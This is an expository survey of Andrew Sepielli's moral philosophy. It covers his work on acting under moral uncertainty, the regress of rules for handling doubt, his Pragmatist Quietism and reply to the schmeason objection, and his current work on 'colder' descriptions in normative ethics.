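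Sepielli's 2016 paper ends with an argument for his own side. Nobody has yet established how the fatty acid DHA affects health, so everyone who studies it has reason to do more research, including those whose present view happens to be right. He thinks the same is true of hard moral questions, such as whether harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions. Hedden's explanation is that the true moral theory will often favour more reflection, because reflection tends to bring people closer to the truth. That doesn't give someone whose view is already right a reason to reflect more. Hedden can add that people have epistemic reasons to think about important matters, but Sepielli believes that uncertainty also gives them a practical reason.

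### Doubt about the rule itself

A person who is unsure what is right may also be unsure how to deal with that uncertainty. Sepielli's example in *What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do When You…* (2014) is Solomon, who must decide whether to jail a murderer named Norman. Solomon thinks retribution probably justifies jailing him. Someone who wrote a book on moral uncertainty advises Solomon to free Norman, because more is at stake if retribution does not justify jailing him. Solomon jails him anyway, because he thinks it is the right thing to do.

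If the author calls Solomon irrational, she ignores his doubts about her rule, although she wrote the book to help people take their doubts into account. If she calls him rational, she seems to imply that any rule is rational for anyone who believes in it.

Sepielli responds by distinguishing different orders of subjective rightness. First-order rightness depends on the probabilities of moral claims, and here it favours freeing Norman. Second-order rightness depends on the probabilities of rules for handling moral doubt, and it favours jailing him if Solomon's view of those rules is the one that counts. Further orders deal with doubts about those rules. Sepielli denies that there is an overall verdict. He thinks the two verdicts are no more contradictory than saying that someone objectively ought to do one thing and subjectively ought to do another.

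Sepielli argues that Solomon never has to choose between the orders, because only one guides him at a time. If he is sure of a rule, he applies it. If he is consciously unsure of it, he can't use it as a guide and has to move up a level.

Sepielli uses the same idea to answer another of Harman's cases. Mary wrongly believes that a bad way of reasoning is a good one, and reasoning that way would lead her to believe a claim that her evidence doesn't support. Harman says she shouldn't believe the claim, even taking her whole state of mind into account. Sepielli says that believing it is irrational relative to her evidence but rational relative to her views about what her evidence supports. This accommodates both intuitions, but Harman asked what Mary should believe, all things considered, and Sepielli answers that there may be nothing to say about that.

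He defends that kind of answer in a handbook chapter, *Subjective and Objective Reasons*. It begins with the 2000 American football draft, in which the San Francisco 49ers chose Giovanni Carmazzi, who never played in a regular-season game, over Tom Brady, who became one of the greatest quarterbacks in history. Sepielli is one of the "Dividers", who say that the team objectively should have chosen Brady but was subjectively right to choose Carmazzi. "Debaters" think there is a further question about what the team should have done, full stop.

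Philosophers in this debate often appeal to a case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, can prescribe drug A, which will relieve a patient's skin complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which. Jill knows that she subjectively ought to prescribe A but objectively ought to prescribe something else, so she seems to face a conflict that only a third kind of "ought" could resolve. Sepielli replies that when Jill judges A to be her best try, she has already taken into account that another drug would be better. Similarly, a division of goods can be fair even if it is nobody's first choice.

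That seems right about Jill, but Debaters have a stronger case when people judge others or their own past. Someone who unknowingly harmed a friend may want to know whether she did wrong, because the answer affects whether she should apologise. Sepielli discusses this argument, and a Divider can reply that she should ask directly whether to apologise.

The orders of rightness don't stop the regress, since a person could in principle be unsure at every level. In *Should You Look Before You Leap?* (2014), Sepielli points out that conscious doubt soon runs out in practice, but he admits that this explains only how people manage to act. Suppose a doctor is unsure whether a medicine is safe for a child. She might prescribe it despite her doubts, or she might first hear "Eye of the Tiger" on the hospital radio and feel a rush of confidence. The child's parents have no reason to prefer the second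 case.

Sepielli therefore claims only that thinking about rules postpones recklessness. A doctor who acts despite her doubts isn't acting at random, since she would never prescribe turpentine. She is relying on some rule without noticing it, perhaps "do what is most probably right". Once she becomes aware of other plausible rules, it is better for her to give them some weight than to ignore them.

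Sepielli is more hopeful in his 2017 paper, because different rules may agree about what to do. Suppose Nadia has a credence of 0.2 in the rule of doing what is most probably best, which favours the meat dish, and 0.8 in the expected-value rule, which favours the vegetable dish. Each rule gives its preferred dish a value of 10 and the other −10. If she follows the more probable rule, she chooses the vegetables. If she instead weighs the two rules by expected value, the vegetables score 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 and the meat scores −6, so she still chooses the vegetables. She therefore doesn't have to decide how to handle her doubts about the rules.

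This works because Nadia strongly favours one rule and the stakes are equal under both, which assumes that values can be compared across rules. Sepielli accepts that agreement becomes harder as the options and rules multiply, though people may still be able to exclude the worst options. In the handbook chapter, he says his answer to the regress is at an early stage.

Christian Tarsney gives a different reply in his 2024 paper "Metanormative Regress: An Escape Plan." He argues that one requirement of rationality, roughly that people act in line with their own beliefs about what they ought to do, applies whatever they think of it. This concedes to the critics that at least one norm doesn't depend on the agent's view of it, but moral doubt can still matter.

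### Moral judgements that are not beliefs

All these replies assume that people can be more or less confident of a moral claim. In his 2018 chapter on decisions under moral uncertainty, Sepielli lists the three most serious worries about his position: assigning intermediate probabilities to moral claims, comparing values, and doubt about the rules. The first is especially pressing for non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgements are attitudes more like desires than beliefs.

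Smith raised the problem in 2002. Nadia may be almost sure that breaking a small promise is slightly wrong, but only suspect that eating meat is gravely wrong. Her judgements vary both in confidence and in the strength of the reasons they concern, but a desire seems to have only one strength. If that strength represents her confidence, nothing is left to represent how wrong she thinks the action is.

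Sepielli replied in "Normative Uncertainty for Non-Cognitivists" (2012), drawing on Mark Schroeder's version of non-cognitivism, on which judging that stealing is wrong means being in favour of blaming people for stealing. The attitude (being in favour) and its object (blaming) can vary separately. Nadia can be strongly in favour of a little blame for breaking the promise, and weakly in favour of a great deal of blame for eating meat.

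Non-cognitivists already needed this kind of structure for another reason. Someone can accept that if lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong, without disapproving of lying at all. Non-cognitivists have to explain what "wrong" means in such a sentence, a challenge known as the Frege–Geach problem. Sepielli argued that any version of non-cognitivism that solves this problem could also answer Smith.

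Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson rejected the proposal the same year in "Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude". A defender of the proposal has to explain why degrees of being in favour should behave like probabilities, which have a maximum and must add up correctly. The link with blame is also doubtful. Hedden notes, in criticising a suggestion from Sepielli's dissertation, that moral theories can differ about blame for reasons unrelated to the strength of the reasons against an action. A person who thinks nobody has free will may oppose all blame and still be certain that cruelty is gravely wrong.

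## Pragmatist Quietism and the research that followed

If Nadia is 70% confident that her promise binds her, there ought to be something for her to be right or wrong about. In his book *Pragmatist Quietism*, Sepielli (2022) argues that there is. He holds that moral judgements are ordinary beliefs, that some of them are objectively true, and that these truths neither need nor allow support from outside ethics.

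Sceptics about morality often say that wrongness would be a very mysterious property, or that the word "wrong" doesn't refer to anything in the way "cat" does. Defenders of morality tend to respond by identifying wrongness with some natural property, offering a theory on which "wrong" does refer, or arguing that anyone who acts at all is rationally committed to certain moral principles. Sepielli rejects both approaches. He is a quietist, which means he thinks that only ethically relevant considerations, such as pleasure, pain, freedom and equality, bear on which ethical views to accept.

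This matches how people make hard moral decisions, since hardly anyone consults a theory of reference to make one. But it is also puzzling because it seems to make what is right independent of what "right" means. Sepielli mainly criticizes other quietists for leaving this puzzle unsolved. Derek Parfit, for example, held that moral truths exist in a "non-ontological" sense, with no part of reality making them true, but said little about how that could be.

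### Deep and superficial disputes

Sepielli's explanation begins with three ordinary arguments. In one, two people disagree about whether a drawer contains any socks. Someone who concludes that it does will expect to see socks when the drawer opens, and can use that belief when getting dressed, packing, or looking for an empty drawer. Sepielli calls such a dispute "deep" because its conclusions affect what people picture or expect to perceive, and guide action as a map does. In *Moral Realism Without Moral Metaphysics* (2016), he had compared a map, which helps anyone going anywhere in a region, with a list of directions, which helps only people who want to go where the directions lead.

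The second argument comes from William James. A man chases a squirrel around a tree, and the squirrel keeps the trunk between them. People disagree about whether the man has gone round the squirrel. They agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, so neither answer changes what they expect to see or how they would find their way around. Sepielli calls this dispute "superficial".

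The third is about whether utilitarianism is true, that is, whether the right action is always the one that produces the most well-being. Sepielli thinks this dispute is superficial too, though he doesn't mean it is unimportant. A utilitarian and her opponent may agree about exactly what will happen if someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Nadia's question is similar. She already knows how her friend and her neighbour will feel. Deciding that promises bind will change where she goes on Saturday and whether she feels guilty, but not what she believes about their feelings.

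Some ethical disputes are deep. Sepielli gave Marshall the example of two friends arguing over whether a bar will be full of "assholes" because a radio station is holding a promotion there. The four combinations are:

| | Deep | Superficial |
|---|---|---|
| Not ethical | Are there socks in the drawer? | Did the man go round the squirrel? |
| Ethical | Will the bar be full of unpleasant people? | Is utilitarianism true? |

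Sepielli uses the table's two diagonal corners to explain why ethics can look like a matter of opinion. People think of socks when they ask whether ordinary questions have right answers, but of utilitarianism when they ask the same about ethics, because that is the kind of ethical question that interests them. They assume it is the same sort of question as the one about socks. When they find that it lacks the usual signs of a right answer, they doubt ethics as a whole, though nobody doubts the study of squirrels because of the squirrel dispute.

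Expressivists, the non-cognitivists who say that moral judgements express attitudes or plans, also deny that such judgements represent the world in the ordinary way. They deny it because of the kind of mental state they think a moral judgement is, whereas Sepielli denies it because of the kind of dispute involved. He can therefore say that moral judgements are beliefs like any others, so he faces neither the Frege–Geach problem nor Smith's question about how a desire could carry a degree of confidence.

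### Values and ethical truth

People say that the squirrel dispute doesn't matter and that you could go either way. According to Sepielli, it lacks three kinds of value, which he calls "truthy" because people usually associate them with truth. A belief has predictive value if it helps someone anticipate experience, general practical value if it guides good action as a map does, and representational value if it simply mirrors the world. A correct belief about the socks has all three.

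In his *Précis of Pragmatist Quietism* (2024), Sepielli uses these values to argue for quietism:

1. Disputes in normative ethics are superficial, and so no truthy value is at stake in them.
2. Theories about moral properties or the meaning of moral words could bear on which ethical view to accept only by bearing on its truthy value.
3. Such theories therefore have no bearing on which ethical view to accept.

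If Sepielli is right, a good deal of moral philosophy mistakenly lets theories from outside ethics decide ethical questions. For example, some philosophers favour utilitarianism partly because it makes rightness easy to reduce to a natural property. Elizabeth Anscombe, as Sepielli reads her, rejected consequentialism largely because she thought the moral "ought" it relies on has no real sense.

Opponents are most likely to contest the claim that ethical beliefs have no representational value. A traditional moral realist can agree that becoming a utilitarian changes nobody's expectations, but still insist that utilitarianism represents the world accurately or inaccurately, because actions either have the property of rightness or lack it. Sepielli replies that disputes about whether such properties exist are also superficial, so no truthy value is at stake in them. Realists who think metaphysics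 uncovers the structure of the world will reject this reply. Sepielli devotes part of a later chapter to what would follow if he were wrong about representational value.

Sepielli says that even if no truthy value is at stake, Nadia can't pick whichever answer she likes, because ethical beliefs influence what people do and feel. If she came to believe that cruelty is harmless fun, she might predict other people's behaviour as well as ever, but she would treat them worse. He calls the value of doing the right things for the right reasons "specifically ethical", and says that this is what people stand to gain or lose in normative ethics.

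He then uses it to define a kind of truth. Roughly, an ethical belief is true if an otherwise ideal adviser who held it would advise people to take all the right actions and no others. An adviser who thought promises never mattered would sometimes tell people to break promises they ought to keep, however wise she was otherwise, so her belief is false. As stated, the test can't distinguish between two theories that recommend the same actions for different reasons, since an adviser who held either would give the same advice. But Sepielli counts acting for the right reasons among the specifically ethical values, so a fuller test could perhaps include the adviser's reasons. He also argues that some ethical truths are objective, meaning that they don't depend on what people approve of or which concepts they use.

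Many philosophers would call the squirrel dispute "non-substantive", and Sepielli uses that word in early sketches of the argument. He drops it for two reasons. First, a non-substantive dispute seems unable to have a right answer, and he wants ethics to have right answers. Second, whether a dispute is substantive is a question for metaphysics or the philosophy of language, so the independence of ethics would depend on a fact outside ethics. He avoids both problems by talking about value instead. A belief can be good at guiding action without being good at representing the world, just as a basketball player can be great at passing and terrible at shooting.

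### Pragmatism

Sepielli's definition of ethical truth contains the word "right", and his whole argument depends on claims about value. Anyone who doubts that values exist will say that he has assumed what he set out to explain.

He responds by explaining everything else in terms of value too. Most philosophers are what he calls representationalists, who fundamentally guide their beliefs by whether they represent the world accurately. A pragmatist, in his sense, fundamentally guides her beliefs by the value of holding them. She believes there are socks in the drawer because believing it has truthy value, and she believes cruelty is wrong because believing it has specifically ethical value. She can agree with the representationalist about every fact. She also doesn't have to think about value while looking for socks, because the question of a belief's value comes up only in unusually reflective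 moments.

Wishful thinking is an obvious worry, since false beliefs can be very pleasant. A pragmatist can answer that such beliefs usually deprive a person of much truthy value, but she still has to explain why comfort should never outweigh that loss.

Sepielli admitted to Marshall that his defence of ethics is "basically question-begging". He thinks everyone else's is too, unless they have nothing to say to some opponents. A philosopher who defends ethics with a theory of reference has to show that the word "reference" itself refers, which is hard to do without relying on the theory. Since every explanation stops somewhere, Sepielli thinks the aim should be to leave as little unexplained as possible. He claims to do this by vindicating ethics in the same way as physics and sports predictions.

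That is a fair answer to a rival whose own starting point is unexplained. It helps less against someone who doubts all claims about value, because Sepielli's approach gives that person grounds to doubt the socks as well as the promise. In the book, he addresses the related objection that pragmatism, which was supposed to make ethics less mysterious, instead makes ordinary subjects as mysterious as ethics.

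His earlier papers show how he arrived at this position. In the 2016 paper he already called himself "more of a quietist", but he offered non-quietists an explanation, from outside ethics, of how moral thoughts could represent the world accurately. Roughly, an accurate representation is one on which people can systematically base successful actions. A philosopher could start with this explanation and then work out the facts about moral properties, without first deciding whether those properties are natural. He called the view "neutral realism". In the book he denies that accurate representation is at stake in normative ethics at all, and uses pragmatism as a general method for deciding what to believe.

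The handbook chapter *Pragmatism and Metaethics* (2017) comes between the two. It discusses Selim Woodworth, who led one of the teams sent to rescue the Donner Party, a group of stranded pioneers. A historian blamed the failure partly on Woodworth's being "no damned good", and people who had known this beforehand could have predicted trouble. But Sepielli considers the objection that, for someone who already knew in detail how Woodworth tended to behave, believing he was bad would be no more useful for prediction than believing he was good. Sepielli treated this as a difficulty for a pragmatist to overcome in 2017, but by 2022 he regarded a lack of predictive value as normal in moral philosophy.

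### Schmeasons and debunking

Sepielli thinks the most serious objection to quietism is that no wider view of the world makes sense of it, and he wrote most of the book to answer that objection. He considers an objection from David Enoch and Tristram McPherson the next most serious. Enoch imagines a community whose members use the concept of a "counter-reason". When they judge that there is a counter-reason to do something, they tend to do it and to criticise people who don't, much as other people do with reasons. But they find it obvious that the pain an action will cause them is a counter-reason to do it. In McPherson's version, people have "schmeason" to do whatever increases suffering.

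A quietist says that there is reason to prevent suffering. Members of the other community say that there is schmeason to cause it. If the quietist can defend reasons only by giving more reasons, the other community can likewise defend schmeasons by giving more schmeasons, and nothing seems to favour either side. McPherson argues in *Against Quietist Normative Realism* (2011) that quietists therefore can't explain what distinguishes the correct normative system from its rivals. Realists with a metaphysics of normative properties can appeal to it. Enoch can say that counter-reasons don't exist, and McPherson can say that being a reason is a robustly normative property and being a schmeason is not.

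Sepielli published his reply, *Quietism and Counter-Normativity*, in *Ergo* in 2021, and the last chapter of the book covers the same material. His reply depends on how "thin" the two concepts are. Wit is a thick concept, with some content built in, so someone who calls a remark the wittiest of the evening because it was so nurturing doesn't understand the word. A completely thin concept has no such content, only links to motivation, feeling and other evaluative concepts.

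If "reason" and "schmeason" are both completely thin, they play the same part in people's lives, and Sepielli would work out what there is schmeason to do by ordinary ethical thinking, just as he does with reasons. He would reach the same answers, so he would conclude that there is schmeason to prevent suffering and that the imagined community is wrong about schmeasons.

Suppose instead that "schmeason" is thicker, with causing suffering built into it. Reasons and schmeasons can then conflict, but Sepielli argues that reasons have more authority, because a standard has more authority the less it settles in advance what is relevant. A basketball player can sensibly ask whether she ought to make the best play when an opponent is lying injured in front of her. Once she has decided that she ought to stop, it would be odd for her to hesitate because stopping isn't the best play. The standard of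 the best play counts only what helps to win the game, and a thick "schmeason" is similarly restricted.

This relies on facts about concepts, which quietists generally treat as irrelevant to ethics. Sepielli makes an exception because he thinks these facts bear directly on which standard has authority, not just on whether some belief about authority is true.

Sepielli concedes that quietists can't secure objectivity if neither concept is completely thin. He finds it implausible that neither is, since a philosopher could simply define a completely thin concept.

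The reply works well against a community that has built suffering into its concept. When both concepts are thin, Sepielli uses his own ethical views to decide what "schmeason" applies to, and the other community can use its own. He grants that he can't show with a neutral argument that the other community is wrong, and says quietists never promised to. So quietists don't have to accept two rival sets of truths, but the reply doesn't give a neutral argument for preferring kindness.

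Sepielli also refuses to look outside ethics when he answers debunking arguments. Evolution favours moral beliefs that help people survive and reproduce, whether or not the beliefs are true. If their truth does nothing to explain why people hold them, it seems that people aren't justified in holding them. Sepielli accepts that the truth of moral beliefs doesn't explain why people hold them, but denies that it has to for the beliefs to be justified. A belief about which socks are in a drawer needs some connection with the socks to be justified, because its truth depends on what is in the drawer. But he says that nothing else has to be the case for it to be true that harming the innocent is wrong, so there is nothing for that belief to be connected with. He admits that this leaves the reliability of moral judgement partly unexplained, and treats that as a drawback to weigh against a theory's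 other merits.

### Familiar and colder descriptions

Wouter Kalf (2023) reviewed *Pragmatist Quietism* for *Ethics*. In 2024 *Analysis* published a symposium on the book, with commentaries by Shamik Dasgupta, Sarah McGrath and Matt Bedke. Sepielli contributed a précis and replies, which are the latest dated publications on his PhilPeople page. By then he had turned to the method of normative ethics, the subject of the second book he planned to work on at Princeton.

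Moral philosophers often describe the world in familiar terms such as harm, consent, property and war. Others suspect that these terms introduce bias, and prefer to analyse them into colder ones before making any moral judgement. This disagreement arises before anyone chooses between utilitarianism and its rivals. Sepielli told the University of Toronto that he favours the colder approach, but has never seen anything close to a satisfactory defence of either. In the abstract of a talk for McMaster University's *Philosophy Speaker Series*, he describes the colder approach in the words of the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, as looking at human life "coldly, and with the eye of a stranger".

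Sepielli's test case is Bennett's treatment of making and allowing in *The Act Itself* (1995). Most people think it is worse to make something bad happen than to allow it, and Bennett asks how the two differ. Suppose a woman pushes a stationary car over a cliff. In another version, the car is already rolling toward the edge and she fails to put a rock in its path. Few of the ways she could have moved would have sent the stationary car over the edge, but almost any of them would have let the rolling car fall. Bennett thinks this is roughly how making and allowing differ, and he doubts that the difference matters morally, because it is hard to see why the number of other ways she could have moved should make her conduct better or worse.

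In "How Should We Conceptualize the World for the Purposes of Moral Theory?", Sepielli argues that the colder description should take priority when the two conflict, certainly in Bennett's case and perhaps elsewhere. He draws on psychology and neuroscience to argue that colder descriptions may be free of biases that affect the ordinary ones. His PhilPeople page gives no journal or date for the paper, which suggests it is still a draft.

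He has been reading researchers including Joshua Knobe and Fiery Cushman, who reported with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in 2008 that people's moral view of an agent affects whether they describe the agent as doing something or allowing it. If disapproval helps determine what counts as doing harm, it is partly circular to defend that disapproval by pointing out that the agent did harm rather than merely allowing it.

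But bias in familiar descriptions doesn't show that more detached ones are reliable. A description of torture as a series of nerve signals might leave readers calm because it omits what is wrong with torture. Sepielli doesn't expect psychology alone to settle the question. He plans to study what happens in people's minds when they use each kind of description, and then to evaluate the findings morally, as a quietist would have to.

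Bennett's argument threatens a distinction that many deontologists rely on. Sepielli also has a separate argument for consequentialism, based on his theory of authority. He claims that the standard of what it would be good to have happen takes even more into account than the standard of what one ought to do. If so, the first standard has more authority, which favours judging actions by how good it would be for them to happen. Sepielli himself calls the claim "odd", and many people will find it hard to accept that anything has more authority than what they ought to do. His published work on consequentialism includes a 2018 chapter, "Consequentialism and the Evaluation of Action qua Action". His PhilPeople page also has an undated handout, "How to Challenge Common-Sense Morality".

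Sepielli told Marshall that he was also starting a project on how cultural forms become exhausted, which covers art, politics and the study of culture.
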